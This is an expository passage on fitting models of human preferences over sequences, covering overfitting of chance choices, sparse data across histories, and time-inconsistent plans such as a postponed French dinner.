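A model with more memory can also fit chance variation as if it were a preference. Suppose someone adds up rewards and is equally likely to choose either dinner plan, with or without the lobster. If an engineer asks each question ten times, the shares choosing French first will differ by at least 30 percentage points about a quarter of the time. A sum must give both questions the same probability, so it cannot fit this difference. A model with memory can fit it exactly, and will then predict the same difference in future choices.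 Engineers can detect this by testing the model on choices they left out of the fit, but they then have fewer choices to fit it to.

More memory also leaves less data for each history. With three kinds of weather, 1,000 comparisons between ten-day holidays cover at most 2,000 of the 59,049 possible sequences. A model that treats every sequence separately would learn nothing about the other 97 percent. A neural network estimates values for the rest by treating similar histories alike, but the engineer may not know which histories it treats as similar.

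### Plans that a later self rejects

Suppose someone wants to spread out good outcomes and doesn't otherwise care about order. If they can have one French dinner in the next five weekends, Loewenstein and Prelec's formula puts it on the third, in the middle. When the third weekend arrives, they may treat the remaining three weekends as a new sequence, with the fourth weekend in the middle, and postpone the dinner. If they also have a slight preference for improvement, they will postpone it again on the fourth weekend.

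Haskell excludes such changes of mind with an axiom called dynamic consistency, which requires that if a person will prefer one plan to another whatever happens in the next period, they already prefer it now. The axiom also excludes hyperbolic discounters who keep measuring delays from the present, so Haskell's results about the smallest memory don't apply to them.

An agent can keep to its plan by remembering the first two weekends and continuing to score all five. It will book the French dinner for the third weekend even if the person no longer wants it then. An agent that starts a new sequence each weekend will follow the person's latest preference, but will keep putting off a dinner that they originally wanted sooner. Engineers could measure how often this conflict arises by asking people to choose a schedule and then asking them again partway through.
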